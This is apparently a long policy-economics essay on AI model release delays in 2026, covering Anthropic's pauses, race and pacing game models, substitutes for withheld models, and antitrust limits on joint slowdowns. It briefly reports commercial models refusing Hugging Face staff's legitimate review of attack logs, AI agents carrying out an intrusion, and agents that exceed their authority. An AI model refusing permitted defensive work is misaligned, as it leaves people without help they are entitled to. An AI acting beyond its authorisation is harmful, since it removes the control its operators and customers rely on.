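A company that waits loses sales and also spends staff time and money on safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. These people would otherwise have been improving the next product. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

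### What did the market do?

Anthropic's shares had been trading for eleven days when the essay appeared. They rose about 7 percent at the opening and closed 15.9 percent up, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. There are better explanations for the rise than investors rewarding the delay.

Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones at that day's close, so index funds had to buy. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed. And investors probably knew about the delay already. Anthropic's October share prospectus had disclosed that it was delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft, as Hindustan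 Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Still, the share price suggests that investors didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

There are no good figures on customers who left because of a delay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second, which was slow growth for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI because customers disliked several of its models, had trouble with Fable's rules on keeping data, and were impressed by Astra. So OpenAI gained on its main rival in the same quarter that it had slowed Astra and paused some training. A few weeks' wait apparently did less harm than a disappointing model would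 have. Over a longer period, the effects of delays and weak models may be harder to separate, since a company that keeps pausing its training will eventually have the weaker model.

Both companies could also afford to wait, while a smaller one might not. According to thezvi, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it would have to pay for whether or not it had a new model to sell.

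Rivals kept launching products. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei's essay. That period overlaps the month in which GPT-6.1 Astra was due. The day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's progress to AI that improves AI.

No rival seems to have postponed a model because OpenAI or Anthropic had done so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects imitation to come through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In the autumn, OpenAI did copy Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier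 Essay*, says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, and even full access would cost much less than holding back a product.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, once committed the company to withholding a model it judged too risky until it had sufficient protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described an early loosening of the policy in May 2025. Anthropic had promised to define its next level of risk in detail before it reached the current one, but released Claude Opus 4 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated.

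In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central safety promise, which was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety measures fell behind. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

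By September Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. By November Anthropic had delayed a model without waiting for anyone else. The February change had removed Anthropic's obligation to delay but still allowed it to do so voluntarily.

Everybody outside the company loses something when it replaces a promise with a decision it is free to reverse. A regulator or a hospital can plan around a promise, and California's attorney general can sometimes enforce one. Nobody can enforce a reversible decision or easily check it. Tech Trenches notes that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining begins, though a false statement in a share prospectus would carry legal risk.

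One defence of the change is that an unconditional promise is worth little if everybody expects the company to abandon it when a rival gets ahead. Anthropic's delays in 2026 may have done more for safety than the old wording would have. But the company delayed when it was rich and close to the lead, so the delays don't show what it would do under worse conditions.

### How soon can people get the same thing elsewhere?

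Open-weight models, which no company can withdraw, limit the benefit of a delay more than any other substitute. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had put the gap at six to ten months. Commey cites both figures but warns that they come from one evaluator and partly from unpublished tests.

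Amodei estimates a longer lead over Chinese developers, though rarely more than 6 to 12 months. He was talking about AI in general, while AISI was talking about hacking.

Mythos was held back for about four months, which is at the lower end of AISI's range. A delay that long can use up most of the time before criminals can download a comparable model. But it may also slow the makers of open models, because some of them train their models on the answers of hosted models and can't use a new model this way until it is released.

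People can't always run the models they can download. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July, eleven days after putting the model online, and recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Other downloadable models are cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

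### Who is delayed?

A delay is meant to slow attackers, but it also keeps the AI system from defenders. Commey asks which group loses more. He models a laboratory that has just finished a system useful to both groups and compares four policies. The laboratory can keep control of access, give the system to chosen defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost no safeguards.

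The three groups outside the laboratory are sophisticated attackers, opportunists and defenders. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organized criminals, will look for a substitute if they can't have the original. They might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. Opportunists misuse a model only when it is easy to get. The defenders are thousands of separate organizations, many of which lack the money or staff to find a substitute.

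Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate, λ per year. Its average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance that it has a substitute by year *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For illustration, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. His formula then gives these results:

| Time since the laboratory began withholding | Attackers with a substitute | Defenders with a substitute |
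|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 10% | 8% |
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

Withholding a model hurts defenders more than sophisticated attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster. Publishing the model after a year would equip the 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders who still had no substitute. But after six weeks, the two groups are almost level, and about nine in ten attackers still have no substitute. On these figures, substitutes are a strong objection to a two-year delay but a weak objection to a six-week one.

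Releasing the model can still be the worse choice after a year. Opportunists would have barely looked for a substitute by then, so release would equip nearly all of them at once. Attackers may also get more use from the model than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so release helps them slightly more than it helps defenders.

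It also isn't certain which group would switch to a rival's product faster. A hospital can sign a contract with another seller, while a criminal may have to get past identity checks. If defenders switch at a rate of 1.5 and attackers at 0.2, publishing after a year adds almost four times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders.

Giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, helps only if they finish their protections before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish in time is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). With Commey's μ of 2.5, or about five months' work on average, defenders finish in time 42 percent of the time with a three-month head start and 70 percent with a year's. If defenders need two years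 on average and attackers three months, even an unlimited head start gives defenders only a one-in-nine chance.

With Commey's illustrative numbers, the best policy is a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards, but it only narrowly beats publishing with safeguards immediately. When he tried 2,048 combinations of numbers, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a head start in 31 percent, lasting control in 18 percent and publication with few safeguards in 7 percent. These percentages shouldn't be read as odds, because they depend on how wide a range of numbers he allowed. The share for lasting control, for example, ran from 8 to 32 percent.

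Commey's model assumes that each group searches independently, so no single leak or foreign release can equip everyone in one day. That assumption is awkward because a popular open-weight model does exactly this. It also assumes that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that chosen defenders never leak the AI model. Commey doesn't claim to have measured anyone's real rate. His question is about publishing weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding when to sell access to models that stay on their own servers, with classifiers that can block opportunists. His comparison between attackers and defenders still applies to their decision, but his ranking of policies doesn't.

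After the July attack on Hugging Face, AI safeguards hindered the defenders. Staff wanted AI to help review more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, but the commercial models they tried refused, apparently because the real attack commands looked like a request for hacking help. The staff finished the review with GLM-5.2, running on their own machines. The attacking agents had reduced safeguards, unlike the models that refused to help the staff. One case can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face still recommends safeguards on hosted models, with a vetted model kept in reserve for emergencies.

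### Why two sellers might both rush

Companies release early mainly because they expect a rival to. Qi, in a preprint that other economists haven't reviewed, describes this as a game between two companies, each developing an AI model. The longer a company works on its model, the better the model gets and the less it harms the public, though each extra month helps less than the one before. The first company to release takes most of the market, and both companies value money now more than money later.

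In Qi's example, a model's quality after *t* periods is 1 − e^(−*t*), where 1 is perfect, and the first company to release gets 70 percent of the market. A company with no rival would release after 2.40 periods, when quality is 0.91. When the harm is also counted, the best release date for society is after 2.64 periods.

Suppose both companies plan to release at 2.40. Either could release slightly earlier and take 70 percent of the market instead of half. The other, expecting this, would release earlier still. The undercutting stops at 0.38, when quality is 0.32, so low that releasing first and taking 70 percent of the market is worth no more than waiting until 2.40 and taking the remaining 30 percent.

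Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38. That doesn't seem right, since each would get half the market and a payoff of about 0.15, when it could let the other go first and later earn 0.21 with a good product. Based on these payoffs, it seems that one company rushes, the other waits, and both earn the same. A company can therefore afford to wait in this game, but outsiders still suffer from its rival's bad product in the meantime.

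The result depends heavily on the advantage of being first. Other market shares in Qi's formula give these dates:

| Share taken by the first to release | Date of first release | Quality at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Nobody rushes if releasing first brings no advantage, but even a small advantage brings the release forward a long way. The AI market of 2026 looks closer to the top of this table than Qi assumes. Many businesses pay for several models, and services like OpenRouter let them switch easily. GPT-5.6 reportedly sold well even though Fable 5 had come out a month earlier.

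Executives may still act as though being first were decisive. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on major tests, and moved resources to speed up the company's response. Qi also points to November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within about two weeks. That fits a race, though companies that buy the same chips and follow the same research might finish at similar times anyway. He counts Anthropic's February policy change as direct confirmation of a race, but its November delay must then count as evidence against one.

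The least convincing assumption is that better models do less harm. It fits faults like unreliability, which more work can remove. But Mythos was dangerous because it was good at hacking, so another six months of work would have made it more dangerous unless that time had gone into safeguards.

Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period can backfire. If companies must announce a finished model and then wait without working on it, they announce sooner. Without the rule, the model goes on sale at time 0.38 with a quality of 0.32. With a compulsory wait of half that time, it still goes on sale at 0.38, but its quality is 0.17. This happens only if the rules stop companies from improving the model during the wait. OpenAI and Anthropic spent their delays improving safeguards, and Qi accepts that a waiting period that allows such work could make the product better.

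### Paying for a wait

In Qi's model, buyers reward the first seller whatever the state of its product. Real buyers may pay more for a model they can rely on, which would let a seller earn back some of what it loses by waiting. A company that lets agents into its accounting system has good reason to avoid one that ignores its instructions. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore easier to justify commercially than most, because the first victim of an agent that exceeds its authority may well be the customer.

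Better misuse classifiers are harder to sell because they mostly protect people other than the buyer and, as Fable 5's customers found, block some harmless work. So competition may reward a company for fixing unreliable agents but not for Anthropic's release pause.

A company that is ahead can also use some of its lead to delay a release. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend six weeks on safety and still release first. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a six-week delay could use up around half of Anthropic's lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay did then.

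How the company uses the time affects how much later delays are worth. Theft is one of the quickest ways for a foreign government to get a substitute, so making the weights harder to steal would lower the attackers' rate in Commey's model. Each week of withholding the AI would then keep it from more attackers. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, though it hasn't said how many a thief could have used.

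Anthropic may not have had a large lead by November. Google claimed that its newest Gemini ranked first on an index of coding agents. A company that is behind has no lead to give up, so this argument gives the makers of most substitutes no reason to wait.

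## When will competitors agree to wait together?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. "I think so," he answered. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes this exchange and asks why companies that would all rather slow down might still fail to. The model in their next paper is easier to start with.

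### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) imagine two companies that each choose how fast to improve their AI, from not at all to a maximum speed, and can change that speed at any time. Safety research and the institutions that deal with AI also improve, at a steady pace slower than the companies' maximum. No disaster happens while the more advanced company stays behind these safety efforts. Once it gets ahead of them, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both companies' profits, whichever company caused it.

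The companies might always race at full speed, or they might pace. When pacing companies are level, they advance to the safety line and then move only as fast as safety improves. If one is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to stop and wait for it.

Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two plans, only racing lasts when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is moderate, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. When the risk is high, only pacing lasts.

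A company's speed lies between 0 and 1, and safety advances at a speed *g* below 1. Company 1 has capability *A*₁ and its rival has *A*₂. Company 1's yearly profit is e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), so each unit of its own capability raises its profit at rate α and each unit of its rival's lowers it at rate β. The model assumes that α is larger than β, so both companies earn more if both improve equally. It also assumes a constant hazard λ, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes when the leader is ahead of safety.

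In an example with *g* = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, both companies start exactly on the safety line. If both race, each gains one unit of capability a year and its profit grows at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If both pace, each gains half a unit a year and its profit grows at 0.1. Pacing together lowers each company's profit growth by 0.1 but removes a hazard of λ, so it pays at least as much as racing when λ is at least 0.1. A hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster within a year. The general threshold for λ is (1 − *g*)(α − β).

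This shows only that both companies would be better off pacing. For pacing to last, it must also be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing its strategy alone. Pacing is an equilibrium only from 0.1 upwards. Below that, either company can race and earn at least what joint racing would give it, whatever its rival does.

Racing, however, remains an equilibrium until the hazard λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α, or 0.15, because pacing alone is worthwhile only above that level. If a company with a small lead paces for a year while its rival never slows down, it gives up half a unit of capability, which lowers its growth by 0.15. When both companies slow down, each recovers part of that loss because its rival does it less damage, but a rival that never slows down does the same damage whether or not the leader paces.

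Between 0.1 and 0.15, two companies can race even though both would prefer to pace. Each is responding sensibly to what it expects the other to do, not acting out of greed or carelessness. A believable agreement would help most in this range.

The table also assumes a discount rate of 25 percent a year, which doesn't affect the two cutoffs. It gives each plan's value in years of current profit.

| Yearly hazard | Racing together | Pacing together | Equilibrium | Longest pause that level companies accept |
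|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only | None |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 6.7 | Either | None |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either | 7 months |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Either | 15 months |
| 0.20 | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing only | 24 months |

The last column applies when the companies have already gone past the safety line. To wait, they must stop completely until safety catches up, while the AI they have already built stays dangerous. If that would take too long, they keep racing, even when the hazard is high. An agreement is therefore easier to reach early, before the gap between AI and safety has grown.

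Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10 percent or more. Spread evenly over the ten years, 10 percent is a hazard of about 0.01 a year, a tenth of what the example requires. The disaster could be milder and more likely than extinction, such as an accident after which governments shut the industry down, but it has to end both companies' profits. A cyberattack that closed a hundred hospitals and left both companies in business wouldn't count, because the companies in the model ignore external harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about such harm would find it easier to pace.

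Faster safety research also makes agreement easier, because companies lose less by waiting. If safety advanced at 90 percent of the companies' top speed, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.03. The model holds the speed of safety research fixed, although AI companies do much of that research themselves and could move more people to it.

### When a rival can hide its progress

A company usually has a better model in its laboratory than the one it sells. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a rival sees each improvement only after a fixed lag, when the company deploys it. Both companies pace as long as everything they see is consistent with pacing. If either discovers that the other has sped up, it races from then on.

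The threat to start racing if a rival does is weaker when secret racing takes a long time to detect. A company that secretly races gains ground while its rival holds back. Once the rival finds out and starts racing too, it can't close the gap, since both are moving at full speed.

With the numbers above, no amount of openness helps if the hazard is below 0.1. At 0.105, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and the agreement fails if the lag is more than about eight months. At 0.12 the companies can tolerate a lag of about three years, and at 0.15 or above they can tolerate any lag. Real lags are usually shorter than these. For example, Anthropic was holding back Mythos in February 2026 and announced it in April. So secrecy should do the most damage when companies are nearly indifferent between racing and pacing, at least if they agree about the hazard.

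This version of the model assumes that only deployed AI can cause a disaster, which is doubtful because OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model it had never released. If unreleased models are dangerous too, a company has less reason to race in secret, because it faces the risk before it makes any profit. But outsiders are also in danger before anyone knows there is something to respond to.

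### If stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in July, starts from different assumptions. Each company develops at full speed until it stops, and then it can never restart. Safety doesn't improve. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is still developing, so AI that already exists is harmless.

Fudenberg and Koh show that if two companies can each see immediately when the other stops, they will develop the technology at least as far as a company without a serious rival would. They will go no further than a company that wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

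With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 as before, suppose the companies are perfectly rational and fully informed, and the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of development. They would do best to stop together after two years, when the hazard matches their joint growth rate of 0.2 and the chance of disaster has reached 18 percent. But if one stops, the other still gains 0.3 from each further year, so it continues. Each knows this about the other. The two limits coincide in this example, and the leading company stops after exactly three years. Competition therefore doubles the chance of disaster, to 36 percent.

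The two papers also disagree about whether openness can make cooperation harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain. In *Racing to Ruin*, very slow detection allows both companies to race until disaster is certain, but faster detection tempts each to let the other stop first. If each company also strongly suspects that the other might be reckless and never stop, they always race to ruin. If the suspicion is moderate, better monitoring can at first make an early stop impossible, because each company then loses little by waiting for proof. Further improvements in monitoring make an early stop possible again.

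The September paper fits the delays of 2026 better, because they were temporary and companies used them to improve safeguards. It also fits the danger from misuse better, because criminals can misuse a model every day it is on sale. The July paper fits an accident during the development of a more powerful model. Neither paper has been tested on real companies, and both leave out development costs, which give a company another reason to want its rival to slow down.

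### What competitors and governments agreed in 2026

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it has 1,386 signatories and urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories wanted a delay to be possible but didn't ask for one to begin. In a sentence quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), the letter says that society "may need the option to buy time".

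Amodei did ask for a slowdown in his essay of 12 September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, sets out his three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with the access an employee would have, much as American bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common checkpoints. A model that can break into software by itself, for example, would have to pass certain alignment tests before anyone developed it further. Companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
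3. The agreement extends to other countries, including undemocratic ones, with international inspections.

Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with the call, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Agreeing required no sacrifice from them, and only the first step led to a commitment from a rival, OpenAI, which promised to admit evaluators as well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't join, arguing that a company already has a strong reason to fix its own models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive addresses dangers to customers better than dangers to everyone else.

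Others thought Amodei had asked for too little. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Congressman Ro Khanna, who wanted to ban AI that improves itself and to impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI breaks the law.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. An outside auditor could make the companies' promises easier to believe, but the reported terms don't require any of them to wait.

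The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the new dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' promises to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also wanted to share good ways of testing advanced models and to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. None of these aims includes a delay, but governments that test models in similar ways would find it easier to agree on when one is needed.

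By 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay, he was asking for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine models, evaluators would work inside every frontier company, and the government could block unsafe models. The law might also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend that wait.

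The wait before building a successor would affect ordinary buyers little at first, because a company could presumably sell the model while its researchers waited to use it. The proposed power to block a model, however, could keep a product from them. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Congress already had bills to consider. The Frontier Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. But the House had only one week left in September before breaking for the midterm elections, and its speaker said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. At the end of November Amodei was still describing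 his plan as an early outline, and Casar was still campaigning for the ban.

### Is a joint delay a cartel?

Suppose the leading cement makers agreed to stop improving their cement for six months, and asked the government to require expensive audits of anyone entering the business. Most people would call that a cartel. The companies would save money on research, sell their existing products for longer and keep newcomers out. All of this would be true even if their executives were sincerely afraid of dangerous cement.

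Officials made much the same case against the AI companies. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption from competition law were asking for barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, the White House adviser David Sacks called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and the exemption a pretext for a cartel.

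Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this objection some support. In the example, joint progress is profitable because a company gains 0.3 from its own improvement and loses only 0.1 from its rival's. If it lost 0.29 instead, both companies would prefer to slow down together at any hazard above 0.005, even though so small a danger would hardly justify a pause. A regulator can therefore infer little about whether a pause is needed from competitors' willingness to wait.

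Even if the companies cooperate, they will not always choose the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that under some conditions both companies earn more by taking turns running ahead of the safety line than by pacing. Outsiders would bear that risk without a say in the agreement.

But a delay can also weaken the companies that accept it. In the model, when the leader paces, the follower keeps racing until it catches up. A pause that applied only to the most capable models would likewise let smaller companies gain on Anthropic and OpenAI. It would protect the leaders mainly if it also imposed costs that smaller companies couldn't afford, the combination that worried Ferguson. The Frontier Act would adjust its audits to a company's revenue and resources.

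Exempting small companies doesn't satisfy every critic. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argued in Freedom Bunker that rules aimed only at companies that can afford many lawyers let those companies write the rules. He also complained that Amodei doesn't explain in his essay how to keep the officials with power over AI honest. Public criteria and a right of appeal would partly answer him, but the government offered neither when it limited GPT-5.6.

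### Does competition law forbid it?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal regardless of its motives or effects. Courts weigh the benefits only when the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project. Joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable looks like such a project, but a promise to "collectively slow capability development" looks like a bare agreement to produce less.

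An agreement among competitors to wait may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

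Competitors that agree to wait risk being sued. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow the technology down.

Companies have therefore asked for protection, though they disagree about how much they need. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so.

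Officials of both parties have mostly taken OpenAI's side on this. In Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who was running the division in the autumn of 2026, offered a meeting to any AI company with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 government statement that lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks. But that statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop a model or when to release it, as a joint delay requires.

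Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption and wanted guidance from the agencies, but very little exists. The government withdrew its general guidelines for cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. A company can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department reopened this service in July, then in August withdrew a letter it had issued to another company in 1987. A letter may therefore reassure a company that plans to delay for a few months, but not one that plans a lasting arrangement.

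John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that the companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down. They could have said that they were writing safety procedures together and that this would slow releases. If the procedures are real, this changes more than the wording, because each company then waits only until its own model passes.

Competitors that adopt common procedures may also agree to limit competition, which can be illegal. European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhaust systems, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about $1 billion in fines. AI companies that agree on a minimum safety standard must remain free to exceed it.

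A law ordering every company to wait would avoid the problem, because companies could obey it without making an agreement with their competitors. It would also apply to companies like Meta that would rather not join.

### What if rivals abroad don't join?

If American companies all waited, they could lose their lead to a country that didn't. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so by his reasoning, Chinese companies' progress limits how long American companies can pause.

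In the model, the risk depends on the most advanced AI, so a company that is behind adds no danger until it passes the safety line. American companies could therefore wait without China for as long as their lead lasts, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. This would be enough for a single repair, but his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every generation of AI. If each generation took that much longer in America and no longer in China, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. The wait might set American companies back by less than that, because Amodei's company exempts safety work from its own version of the wait and people can do other research meanwhile.

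Even if Chinese companies never slowed down, an American company with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while when the hazard was above the higher cutoff, because this would protect it from disaster. Its rival would get the same protection without slowing down. At a moderate hazard, the American company would race. Agreement with China therefore matters most when the hazard is serious but not overwhelming, and in that range each side also needs to believe that the other will keep its word.

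### Promises that depend on others

Hassabis answered in January that he would support waiting if everybody else waited, which is a conditional promise or close to one. Such a promise is safer for a company to make than an unconditional one like Anthropic's old policy, because the company doesn't have to keep it alone. It can still fail if each company waits for another to go first.

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company and its competitors all pause. No company has to volunteer to pause first or guess at a rival's intentions. But a company could avoid triggering the pause by testing less thoroughly, so outsiders would have to run the tests or at least watch them.

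In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies need no contract to pace themselves, because each one paces while it sees the other pacing and races if it doesn't. American law generally allows a company to copy its competitor's behaviour without an agreement, but announcing the terms in advance is riskier. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of inviting its only real rival to collude, because its chief executive had told investors on what terms he would end a price war. A chief executive who publicly says "we'll pause if they will" is doing something similar, though with more public sympathy.

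The threat to race again is also risky to rely on. It works only if everybody believes it. If a company misreads a rival's new model and carries out the threat by mistake, both companies race permanently.

Better monitoring makes such mistakes less likely. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company could report its progress before it deploys a model, which would shorten the time in which the company can gain by cheating. Holland & Knight point out that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with its competitors, so the most useful step towards a joint delay may also be the legally easiest. Its usefulness depends on what the evaluators can see and whom they can tell, because an evaluator who may report only to management does not reassure the company's rivals.

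Anthropic supports a much longer wait when its competitors must wait too. On its own, it waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model for research on future models, and it calls this rule an experiment and says the wait may get longer. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make every company wait four to six times as long.

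## Who decides that the flaw is fixed and the wait is over?

Dario Amodei's proposed law would let a government agency extend the 60-to-90-day wait at its own discretion, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would worry that the agency could keep extending the wait for years, while regulators would worry that the 90 days will run out before anyone has finished examining the model.

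The two sides can settle these fears most easily before the delay begins, while each still has something to offer. A seller that has withdrawn its product can only ask for permission to sell it again, and a regulator that has agreed to an end date has little to bargain with after that date passes.

In the invented example, the buyer lost 10 for each month without the product. Waiting two months saved it an expected 6 in harm, so it wanted a payment of 14 to wait. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the repair takes four months instead of two. If the buyer trusts the regulator to end the delay when the repair is done, it expects to wait 2.6 months and wants 20. If it suspects that a late repair would become an excuse to wait a full year, it expects to wait five months and wants 44. A believable four-month limit would therefore reduce the payment by 24 without shortening the actual wait.

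A fixed two-month delay would also reassure the buyer, but 30 percent of the time the product would go on sale unrepaired. For everyone combined, the delay would prevent expected harm of 42 (70 percent of 60) at a cost of 20, a net gain of 22. Waiting up to four months would prevent all 60 at an expected cost of 26, a net gain of 34.

### A date, a test or a judgement

A date is the easiest exit condition to plan around, and anyone can check whether it has passed, but it isn't tied to whether the flaw is fixed. A seller that only has to wait can let the time pass without repairing much, and a regulator that isn't ready can ask for a later date, as happened with the limits on 5G near airports.

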